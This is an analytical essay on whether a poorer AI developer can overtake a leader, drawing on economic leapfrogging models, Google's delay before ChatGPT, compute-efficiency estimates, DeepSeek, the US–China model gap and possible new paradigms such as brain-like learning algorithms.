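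*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) formally models how one country overtakes another when the leader's experience becomes a handicap. The model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers who are equally good at growing food. Manufacturing gets more productive with practice. British factories learn from one another, but their knowledge doesn't reach America. Britain starts with far more practice, so it makes all the manufactured goods and America grows all the food.

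If people spend 0.6 of their money on manufactures, British workers receive 0.6 of the world's income and American workers 0.4. The British wage is therefore 1.5 times the American wage. Then a new technology appears. A British worker makes 10 units with the old technology but would make only 8 with the new one, so no British firm wants it. An American worker would also make 8, but for lower pay. With the American wage set at 1, the unit costs are:

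New technology in America: 1/8 = 0.125

Old technology in Britain: 1.5/10 = 0.15

American firms can undercut the British with a technology that the British rightly consider worse. Because the American wage is two-thirds of the British wage, any starting productivity above 6.67, two-thirds of Britain's 10, would have been enough. For the same reason, American productivity with the old technology must have been below 6.67, or America would already have been producing manufactured goods.

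Little changes at first. The British wage drops to 1.25 times the American wage, which keeps British goods competitive, and a tenth of American workers leave farming for factories. But the Americans are gaining experience with a technology that has a lot of room to improve, while the British are learning less and less from a mature one. Once American productivity passes 10, America makes only manufactures and Britain has to grow some food. If it passes 15, Britain produces only food. Britain is then the low-wage country and could overtake America in the same way when the next technology arrives.

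Brezis and colleagues had in mind the Dutch, whose income per head in 1700 was about 50% higher than Britain's. The Dutch led in shipping, banking and trade, and saw little to gain from cotton spinning. The poorer English took it up, and by 1820 Britain was ahead.

The paper gives four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging:

1. Wages in the leading country are much higher than in the challenger.
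2. The new technology looks unproductive at first to people experienced with the old one.
3. Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.
4. The new technology can eventually become much more productive than the old.

The British firms in the model look ahead, but each still has reason to wait. A firm that switched early would pay for the inefficient first years, while every other British firm would benefit from what it learned. Even if it expected all the others to switch at once, it would do better to keep the old technology until the new one had become cheaper. Each firm reasons this way, so none switches. Britain as a whole would gain from switching, and Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government might pay firms to do it.

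*Disruptive Timing*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, finds that a company that keeps everything it learns can still get stuck with an old technology. In its model, an established firm and a newcomer each get better at the technology they are using. If the established firm switches, it pays a fixed cost and loses what it has learned about the old technology. In one set of examples, only the fixed cost varies. At 0.2, the established firm switches at once and the two share the market. At 1.5, it never switches and eventually loses the whole market. At 1.0, the newcomer holds back for 1.21 units of time so that the established firm becomes too practised at the old technology for switching to be worthwhile.

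The paper suggests Cloudflare, which speeds up websites by storing copies of them around the world, as a possible example of such an entry. Cloudflare entered the business using software on ordinary computers, more than ten years after that approach had become well known. By then the established firm, Akamai, had spent many years building a network of specialised hardware, and in 2025 it still hadn't switched to software on ordinary computers. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows whether Cloudflare waited on purpose.

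In this model, a new technology that improves at a moderate pace is more dangerous to an established firm than one that improves very fast. The firm eventually sees that it must switch to the fast-improving technology, and does so, whereas the slower one stays inferior for so long that the firm becomes entrenched in the old technology.

### Google before ChatGPT

Google was slow in two ways. It kept its chatbots from the public, and it spent too little on building bigger ones.

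The replacement effect explains the first kind of slowness well. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that two Google researchers had built a chatbot more than two years earlier. Executives reportedly feared that releasing it could hurt the company's reputation and its search advertising business, worth over $200 billion. OpenAI had no advertising business to protect. *Disruptive Timing* estimates that switching immediately from ordinary search to generative AI would have cost Google tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in profit, and argues that waiting was reasonable.

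At a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its AI head, Jeff Dean, said that a company of its size had to move "conservatively" because of the risk to its reputation, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo reported their concern that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products. Trust can slow a leader much as existing profits do, since a well-known company has a lot of it to lose and a start-up has very little.

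ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in two months, and Google's caution soon ended. By February 2023 it was showing a rival chatbot, Bard, in a demo described in Mollman (2023) as "demoralizing". The change fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument. While Google thought nobody else would replace search, a chatbot was worth only the profit it would add to what search already earned. Once a rival had released one, Google's existing profits were at stake too, so moving quickly became much more valuable.

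Google's leaders disagree about whether the delay was a mistake. In Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (April 2026), Pichai says the company chose to wait because LaMDA, its chatbot at the time, wasn't reliable enough. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a similar reason at Stanford in December 2025, but said the company had "messed up". According to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he thought Google had been too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". Both men were speaking years later and have reputations to protect, so the reports from 2022 are better evidence of motives.

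Brin also said that Google underinvested after the transformer paper and didn't take the technology seriously enough. The replacement effect explains this less well, because training a larger model in private would not have reduced Google's search advertising. Still, a company that doesn't plan to sell something has less reason to build it. Google may have underestimated how much better the models would get with more compute, a mistake that a company with no existing profits to protect could also make.

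The case supports the premise that a leader might adopt a method too slowly to keep its place. Google held back a system it considered unreliable, which is part of what people hope a cautious leader would do, and a smaller company went ahead of it. But OpenAI won with a method that Google had published, so it did not leapfrog Google through a secret discovery. Google also recovered a good deal of ground, and four years later Gemini 4 Argon was roughly five months behind the best public models. *Disruptive Timing* points out that while a leader is losing ground, an observer can't tell whether it will recover, and Google's later progress suggests the more hopeful reading was right.

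### Leading AI laboratories today

OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason than Google had to hold back a better method. They earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their models, but neither is a monopolist. If one held back a better system to protect its current one, its customers could switch to the other. Gilbert concludes that competition most clearly encourages new products when rivals already compete hard and the new product makes the old one obsolete. Both conditions hold for AI models.

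A leader should have even more reason to adopt an efficiency breakthrough. Gilbert finds modest evidence that large firms gain more from cheaper processes, because they apply the saving to more output. If one developer spends $30 billion a year on compute and another spends $3 billion, a method that cuts the compute needed for the same work by two-thirds saves the first $20 billion a year and the second $2 billion. Leaders' quick interest in DeepSeek's methods is consistent with this.

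Some followers in AI are Christensen's kind of newcomer, offering weaker models that are cheap or free to download. The leaders serve the same customers, though, by selling small, cheap models alongside their large ones.

Henderson and Clark's explanation is harder to dismiss. Today's laboratories have separate specialists in pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models for customers, and this division could become a handicap if a new system combined these activities. The size of the handicap is hard to estimate because outsiders don't know how easily these companies could reorganise.

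The conditions in the 1993 model give a more detailed test.

*Much higher wages for the leader.* Competing laboratories buy similar chips and hire from much the same pool of researchers, so the leader doesn't pay 1.5 times as much for them. But the leader can use them more profitably. If a chip earns $3 an hour running the leader's popular AI model and $1 running the follower's, an experiment on that chip costs the leader three times as much in lost sales. That could make a follower more willing to try an unusual method, but the effect is weaker than that of wages in the economic model, because investors can give a leader enough money to both serve customers and experiment.

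A leader may be slow to adopt a better method if it looks worse at first. This doesn't apply to an efficiency breakthrough, which is better from the day someone discovers it, so an experienced developer has no reason to reject it. A new paradigm could easily look worse at first, because a young kind of system would have to compete with one on which the world has spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Early chatbots looked worse as replacements for search because they confidently gave wrong answers.

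A leader may be slow to adopt a better method because its experience doesn't carry over. Google's experience did carry over. It had invented the transformer, trained large models and built its own chips, which helps explain why it could come back. Some of a leader's assets, such as chips, data and people who can run huge experiments, would probably be useful under most new methods. A new method could make them useless, but assuming that it would is a much stronger assumption than assuming it is better.

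People who fear a new paradigm assume that it has much more room to improve than the current one. The leapfrogging model also requires the old technology to have nearly stopped improving, so that the follower gains on the leader every year. Current AI methods are still improving quickly, so a new method that starts behind would have to improve even faster to catch up.

Even if all four conditions held, a laboratory would differ from a British factory because it can keep much of what it learns from an experiment. In the 1993 model, a firm can't keep what it learns, so no firm gains by switching early, but a laboratory might. Suppose the old method stays at 10 and the new one starts at 8 and gains 1 a year up to 15. A laboratory that switches completely loses 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, breaks even in the third, and gains 1 and 2 in the next two. Leaving interest aside, it has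 recovered its losses after five years and is ahead from then on. It can also switch partially, putting a tenth of its chips on the new method while serving its customers with the old one.

This makes lock-in much weaker for a laboratory than for the countries in the model, but doesn't remove it. In *Disruptive Timing*, firms become entrenched even though they keep all their learning, and the main conclusions hold when the established firm can sell both technologies at once. Five years is also a long time for a company whose rivals release better models every few months. A laboratory under that pressure might put off a method whose benefits would come in year six, even if it would gain in the end.

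Some of what an AI laboratory learns spreads to its competitors. If most of the lessons from a new method leaked within months, a leader might let someone else pay for the early failures, much as the British firms did. Waiting would also be safer, because the same leaks would let the leader copy the method. In the 1993 model, the leading country can neither learn the new technology from abroad nor get ahead of the followers in practising it at home. An AI leader can probably do at least one of these.

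The model fits a contest between countries somewhat better than one between companies. American laboratories share researchers and ideas more easily with one another than with Chinese ones, and each might wait for another to try something unproven. *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition* (Furukawa, 2014) allows knowledge to cross borders, unlike the 1993 model. Even so, a lagging country can take the lead only if it innovates as well as copies, and it then benefits from both. By that reasoning, the United States would have more to fear from Chinese laboratories that do original research than from those that only copy.

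## Whether a cheaper method can put a poorer developer ahead

A leader has no reason to refuse a method that saves compute, so such a method can put a poorer developer ahead only while the leader doesn't have it. Even then, the saving has to make up for the chips the poorer developer lacks.

### How large efficiency gains are

Efficiency gains come from better network designs, cleaner training text, better methods for adjusting a network's weights, and better ways of dividing compute between a bigger network and more text. Researchers express these gains as multiples of compute, so a developer with a 3x gain can get the same result with a third of the compute.

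Most efficiency gains are small. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and once in a while one of about 10x. Six improvements of 1.2x would multiply to about 3x if each worked as well in combination as alone, but often they don't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested well-known improvements in small models, separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but the actual combined gain was 7.9x.

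Estimates of the yearly gain disagree, partly because they measure different things. The standard estimate, from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, covers only pretraining, and the researchers got a wide range of answers from dozens of ways of modelling the trend. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt the same history from individual inventions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public recipes and data sets. They found that better data gave a 12x gain and better models 3.7x between 2019 and 2025. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they come to about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year.

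The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and it counts gains from post-training.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large models | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
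| Epoch AI, pretraining | 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Amodei, a guess | early 2025 | about 4x |
| MIRI, cheapest model at each level | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

MIRI's much higher figure measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing result falls. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, and no growth in that compute, could match the leader's present model in about 25 months if the requirement fell 3x a year, ten months at 16x, and seven months at 60x. The faster rates would keep the follower close behind the leader but wouldn't put it ahead, because the leader would also have advanced in the meantime.

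### A tenfold lead in compute against a 3x breakthrough

Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both use the same methods. The follower discovers a method that triples the work each unit of compute can do, and keeps it secret. The follower is still behind, because its one unit now does the work of three, against the leader's ten. When the leader learns the method, its compute does the work of thirty units and the ratio is ten to one again.

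Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1x a year. If methods also improve 3x a year, a leading model has about twelve times the effective compute of one from a year earlier. At that pace, a tenfold advantage is a lead of eleven months, and a 3x breakthrough moves a trailing developer forward about five. The leader would still be about six months ahead if it had kept working, but about a month behind if it had used seven months of its lead for safety work.

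To overtake a leader that never paused, the follower needs an efficiency gain of more than 10x. A 12x breakthrough would put it ahead by less than a month, and only until the leader had trained a model with the same method. The follower could also combine several smaller secret methods. Two 3x methods make 9x, which isn't enough, but three make 27x, which is plenty if the leader finds none of them and has no secrets of its own.

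The example slightly overstates the leader's advantage, which depends on how much compute each developer puts into its best model. A leader with 100,000 chips may need most of them for customers and experiments and train its flagship on 20,000. A follower with 10,000 chips and few customers could put 8,000 into a single run. The leader would then be using only 2.5 times as much compute, so a secret method that is three times as efficient would put the follower ahead. The leader could respond by moving chips from customers to training, but it would lose revenue, and the new run would still take months.

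If every developer gets a new method at once, it helps followers and leaders in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model.

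Amodei's essay illustrates both effects with invented numbers. A $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The table continues his example with a series of 10x gains that both developers adopt.

| | Follower spending $10 million | Leader spending $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 60% |
| After one 10x gain | 60% | 80% |
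| After two | 80% | 100% |
| After three | 100% | 100% |

After each gain, the follower has the score the leader had before the gain. The gap doesn't close until the leader runs out of tasks to solve. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and their example is reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A leader in such a field loses its advantage without anyone leapfrogging it. Steeply diminishing returns would have a similar effect. But when a system's value comes from beating an opponent, as in automated trading, even a slightly better system can still be worth a great deal.

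Later in the paper, Pilz and colleagues drop the assumption of equal access, and the leaders then do better. Big developers hire many of the best researchers and often find new methods first. They have also stopped publishing those methods. OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. This autumn Anthropic let outside evaluators study its research, but it redacted most of the evidence they found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". By contrast, the best-known Chinese followers give their models away and often describe how they made them. At present, then, leaders are better placed than followers to benefit from a secret method.

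### Whether a developer with little compute can find the methods

Some methods save more compute when a developer has more of it. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design that language researchers commonly used before it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest standard of prediction and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. By extrapolation, they estimated a 77-fold saving at 2017 compute budgets, and a 352-fold saving for an early form of the transformer at 2023 budgets.

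A second invention of this kind was Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger network and more text. The researchers estimate that it was worth another 3.7x by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress they could explain. Most of the other improvements were worth less than 2x each, and the ones they tested gave about the same saving at any size.

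A leader that adopts a follower's method might end up further ahead than before. If the leader has ten times the follower's budget, and the method is worth 3x to the follower and 6x to the leader, the leader's advantage grows from 10x to 20x. A poor developer may also overlook such a method, since it can look ordinary in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better.

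These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest models today have trillions. Epoch AI's total for the same period is also 6.5 times the reconstruction's, a gap the researchers attribute to better data, many small improvements or errors in their own extrapolation.

Many useful methods need little compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. A developer with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could have produced half of them. A developer can also make a discovery on a small budget that is useful only on a large one. *Attention Is All You Need*, the Google paper that introduced the transformer, reported training it on a single machine with eight chips. That weakens the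 argument that poor developers will miss the biggest ideas, but it doesn't show who gains most from them. Patel and Han argue that model design has contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, because bigger networks and longer runs tend to break down in new ways. On that view, better designs are less useful to a developer that can't afford such runs.

Developers' own AI systems now do part of this research, which may help whoever has the best ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's main result, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how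 METR analyses the benchmarks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't yet held the research back, though it still might, especially if the important methods only prove useful in large runs.

OpenAI, already one of the leading developers, has also sped up. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, its models' average error in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Extra compute also lowers this error, so the drop doesn't measure efficiency alone. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a one-time jump rather than a lasting acceleration, with OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then applying two years of saved-up research and a stock of unused compute all at once.

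### DeepSeek and the $6 million model

DeepSeek is the main example behind the fear that a developer could match its rivals for much less money. It grew out of a side project at a Chinese hedge fund, and few people outside the industry had heard of it before January 2025. In December 2024 it released V3, an ordinary pretrained model. The next month it released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3 so that the model would reason at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced that kind of model in September 2024 with an early version of o1.

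News reports focused on the cost of V3, just under $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical paper calculated this figure for one successful training run by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The paper said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called it "misleading" for that reason. The figure also excluded the second stage of training, which turned V3 into R1. Amodei mentions reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the relevant Nvidia generation, worth about $1 billion.

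The app went to the top of Apple's App Store, and investors sold American technology shares, which lost $1 trillion in value according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Investors probably expected that developers who needed fewer chips would buy fewer. Amodei called the fall baffling because, in his experience, companies put all their savings into building a smarter model, so their spending stays just as high.

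Amodei also argued in his essay that V3 was normal progress. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet seven to ten months before DeepSeek trained V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars, and Sonnet was still clearly ahead on some tasks, such as real-world programming. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

Amodei then compared the saving with the trend. If costs fall about 4x a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train by then. He judged V3 to be worse than the American models by about 2x in compute, so he expected its cost to be about eight times lower. At DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.6 million, V3 beat the trend only if the American models had cost more than about $45 million. Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders can't tell whether V3 did, but none of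 his figures is close to the hundredfold saving that some headlines implied.

Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would also hurt his company's Chinese rivals. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* presented his essay as a case for living under all-powerful American AI instead of the Chinese kind. The essay didn't mention R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. The team behind a well-known reasoning test had called it much more important than R1. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether the big laboratories already knew the technique or Amodei was playing it down.

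If DeepSeek used a method the leading American companies lacked, a trailing developer made a real discovery. Nobody outside those companies could tell whether they already had it, because they don't publish such methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, still lists how DeepSeek came close to o1 so quickly with less compute among the field's most heated debates.

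By Amodei's own figures, DeepSeek appears to have been a more serious threat than the poor follower in the worked example. If the reports about its chips were right, the major American companies had only two or three times as many, so a 3x efficiency gain that DeepSeek kept secret might have brought it about level. But DeepSeek published its methods along with its models, so American laboratories could use them at once. Amodei predicted that they would use them in models costing billions of dollars.

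American developers did spend more. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's count of private AI investment in the United States as $285.9 billion. The previous year's edition of Stanford's index gave $109.1 billion. Those totals include much besides training, and spending was already rising before R1 came out, so DeepSeek may have had little to do with the increase. Still, the drop in chip demand that investors seemed to fear in January 2025 didn't happen, and developers have added chips ever faster.

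Another of Amodei's forecasts has been less accurate. He thought several companies could build good reasoning models only because the technique was new and cheap to scale, and that this would soon change. Nearly two years later, more companies can build them, and many of those companies are Chinese.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

According to Epoch AI, every model to lead its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In the worked example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute was also seven months behind if the compute needed to catch up fell 60x a year. At the standard rate of 3x a year, the gap should have been far wider, unless Chinese developers had nearly as much compute as American ones.

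The gap was at the low end of that range for much of 2026. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Bloomberg's analysts put the Chinese shortfall at 9% in May and 6% in June, after it averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had just taken first place in a worldwide ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself.

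Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it came third on Artificial Analysis's composite index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot picked.

Percentages make these gaps look smaller than they are. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found in May equaled eight points on its index, or about 5% of a leading model's score. Stanford's April figure of 2.7% and the 3% that the state newspaper China Daily reported in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) could each represent a lag of a couple of months. The analysts also use different tests, so a fall from 6% in one publication to 3% in another is weak evidence of a trend.

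*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this trouble by giving each period its own tests. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and, at present, agents. In each era, a closed laboratory jumped ahead with a new kind of training, and open developers then worked out what it had done. Each time, they have caught up in half the time it took before. Cloutier and colleagues also argue that the latest open models matter more commercially than R1, which in their view nobody used for valuable work. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich.

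By late November, people were talking about a widening gap. Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and blamed American export controls, China's immature chip systems and a crackdown on distillation.

Part of the change may be due to timing, because a lead counted in months grows by a month every month until the follower releases something better. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lead. With no better Chinese model in the meantime, a four-month lead in mid-September becomes more than six months by the end of November. The leaders also advanced in November, when Fable 5.2 raised the record on Epoch AI's index by five points, or about four months of progress at the trend of 14 points a year. One good Chinese release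 could undo much of the widening. Chip limits and the crackdown would have to slow several releases in a row before anyone could tell their effect from bad timing.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's makers have already paid for the trial and error, so the copy costs much less. This may be one reason MIRI's rate for catching up is so much faster than the rates for pretraining. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek took no position on whether the company had distilled American models.

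Accounts differ on how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Officials who want tighter controls have some reason to stress distillation, and Chinese companies have an obvious reason to play it down. Distillation fits a pattern of following closely without passing, since a model that learns from another's answers learns mainly what the other can already do. It also works only on models that outsiders can query, so a leader that kept its best system private would be much harder to distil, though it would have to give up the sales.

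Amodei expected export controls to greatly widen the difference in compute between the United States and China with the next generation of data centres. The United States has a large advantage in compute, yet the gap in capability narrowed until this autumn. Chinese developers have become good at economising on compute, and Bloomberg's analysts describe them as accepting somewhat weaker models in exchange for much lower computing costs. Some have also begun to do without American hardware. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Customers liked the model at its price, but that doesn't mean it led in capability.

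### Whether any efficiency gain has yet put a follower first

No cheaper method has yet put a much poorer developer in first place overall. Epoch AI's record has no such case, and in mid-2026 State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* still treated it as an open question whether a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard and stay there. The closest case is GLM-5.2's first place in agentic coding, which is only one kind of task. The Chinese developers' more efficient methods may have contributed to that result, but so may distillation or a decision to concentrate on programming.

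Richer followers have taken the lead several times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went to the top of Epoch AI's index on 31 March 2025 with a score two points above o1's, and OpenAI's o3 passed it sixteen days later. Two longer changes in the lead each followed a speed-up at a single company. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that this put OpenAI in front. Anthropic's models began to improve faster only in late 2025, by a similar factor, and Anthropic then took the lead.

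The first of these speed-ups came from reasoning models, a new method that can count as an efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models improved performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, although each answer costs more to produce. A 10x gain is as large as any on Amodei's list, and it changed the order of the leading developers. But the company that found the method was already one of the richest in the field, and within months rivals had working versions, including R1.

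Anthropic's rise is harder to classify. If METR is right, AI assistance accounts for most of the current speed-up, and a secret research advantage could keep Anthropic ahead. nostalgebraist suspects that the speed-up was largely the same reinforcement learning boost that OpenAI had a year earlier. In that case, Anthropic overtook OpenAI by adopting a known method and then improving slightly faster.

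To catch up, a follower needs an efficiency gain as large as the leader's advantage in the compute behind its best model. Between companies that can all afford the largest training runs, that advantage may be no more than 1.5x or 2x, and developers regularly find gains of that size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore have good reason to fear one another's efficiency breakthroughs. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a gain of 10x or more. The leader also has to miss it, and it has to stay secret through at least one training run. The one clear gain of that size in recent years came from OpenAI, and DeepSeek had a version of it about four months later.

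## Whether a new paradigm can make a lead worthless

Improvements to current methods are rarely large enough to put a much poorer developer ahead. A new paradigm could be large enough, and it might also depend less on the leader's main advantages, such as chips and experience with very large training runs. A company two years ahead in language models might then have almost no head start in building the new kind of system.

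### A brain-like algorithm on a few chips

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the strongest case that a new paradigm will make a lead worthless. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI that learns the way brains do. "Foom" is slang for an AI going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or months.

Byrnes starts from what people can do that AI can't. A person can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from anything smarter, and in mid-2025 no AI could. Byrnes thinks large language models never will, because nearly all their ability comes from imitating human text. But he argues that some learning method must be able to, because the brain has one. He looks for it mainly in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units that start out more or less random and learn by the same procedure. That procedure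 can't be enormously complicated, since the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. It also wasn't designed for science, yet it was enough to invent rockets and computers. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple algorithm that no one has found yet.

He also guesses that the algorithm might need only one gaming graphics card to train a system as capable as a person, using a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²². One commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, very roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

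The third part of the argument is speed. Language models became useful early because they could copy what people had written. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so Byrnes expects it to look useless for a long time. He thinks most of the hard work would be over by the time it did anything clearly impressive. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence, an AI much better than people at nearly everything, would take up to 30 person-years of research and at most two years. He compares this to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned go and chess by playing against itself. Most of the work on such a program went into getting it to the level of a skilled player, and it took little more to get it far past the best humans.

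With today's methods, a small group with ten chips has no chance against a leader with a million. But Byrnes thinks roughly ten good chips could train the new kind of system in a couple of weeks, and anyone can afford ten. He expects tens of thousands of groups could do it once they knew how.

Even so, the leader's other chips wouldn't become worthless. If the method leaked after a month, the leader could train its own version a few weeks later and run far more copies of it than the small group could. The leader's advantage in compute would fail to protect it only if the small group kept the method secret long enough to build something decisive. Byrnes thinks that could easily happen, because superintelligence might arrive before its developers had finished testing, let alone released anything.

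Byrnes wants people to work on safety before the new paradigm arrives. He regards the search for it as part of the problem, and doesn't think the prospect of a new paradigm is a reason for the leading companies to hurry. A jump this large would overtake even a leader that had never paused.

He offers the figures as opinions. He doesn't defend the compute estimate in the post, and he says superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away but warns that nobody knows.

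### Developers betting on another route

Several well-funded companies share Byrnes's doubts about language models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Sutskever thinks scaling up language models brings diminishing returns. In his view, their main weakness is that they do brilliantly on particular tasks but fail when the setting changes. He wants a learning mechanism closer to the brain's, with its own internal feedback.

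SSI is tiny but rich. 凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) found 33 people on LinkedIn in July who were listed as working there. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that it has raised $7 billion, and in July the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest, reportedly another $5 billion. SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within a year. Sutskever said that the company had research worth scaling up and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so. So the developer that most resembles Byrnes's small group doesn't seem to think a few chips will be enough.

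There is little public evidence that SSI's idea works. By late August it had published no research, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Nvidia invested after seeing some of SSI's confidential work, which is mildly encouraging, but the deal also moved SSI from Google's chips to Nvidia's. In August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of SSI's investors, said he had tried a new model that would be the year's most important release. He didn't name it, and others guessed it was SSI's. There was also an unverified rumour that a company outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. Three months later, Anthropic and OpenAI still led Epoch AI's index.

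Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). At a conference covered in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he said he regards language models as a dead end. AMI is building world models, which learn how physical surroundings change and what an action would do to them. LeCun's design, JEPA, predicts only an abstract summary of what comes next, whereas a language model predicts the next word and a video generator has to produce every pixel. JEPA can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

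Tech Times reports that research papers from LeCun's circle in May supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current models are still brittle. In September, a vice-president of AMI said the company was still doing research and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch story.

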